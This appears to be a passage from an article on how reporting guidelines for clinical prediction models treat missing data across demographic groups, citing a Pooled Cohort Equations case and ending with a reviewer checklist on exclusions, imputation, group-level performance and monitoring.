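The equity extension has the most direct question about missing data, but it covers only whether the authors reported the differences. A model with very unequal amounts of missing data passes if its authors disclose this. The extension's explanatory notes recommend multiple imputation so that developers can keep all participants. This is reasonable compared with excluding people, but simulations by Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that multiple imputation suits testing only if the hospital will require complete data or use multiple imputation itself.

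Siddique and colleagues tried an early version of the extension on the Pooled Cohort Equations, a model of cardiovascular risk. They found no report of how many people in the development data had missing values, overall or by race. The developers had excluded participants with missing predictors, and without those counts readers could not tell whether this removed more Black than White participants.

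The extension is based on a small survey in which nine of the 21 invited US-based experts took part. Its wording follows the older PROBAST, so reviewers who use PROBAST+AI have to match the questions themselves.

### What a reviewer should find

A paper or model document should contain:

- a description of what the software does when a patient lacks a value, with the stored medians, regressions or submodels
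- the number of patients excluded at each step and the outcome rate among them, by group
- the share of values missing for each important predictor, by group and by outcome
- clinicians' explanation of why the main predictors are missing
- a test that includes patients with incomplete records and fills their gaps as the hospital will
- a comparison of at least two methods on the same patients, with each group's FNR, AUC, calibration, confidence intervals and number of outcomes
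- a check of how the group results change if the missing values differ from the imputed ones
- a plan for tracking missing data and performance by group and site, with a named person who will act on changes
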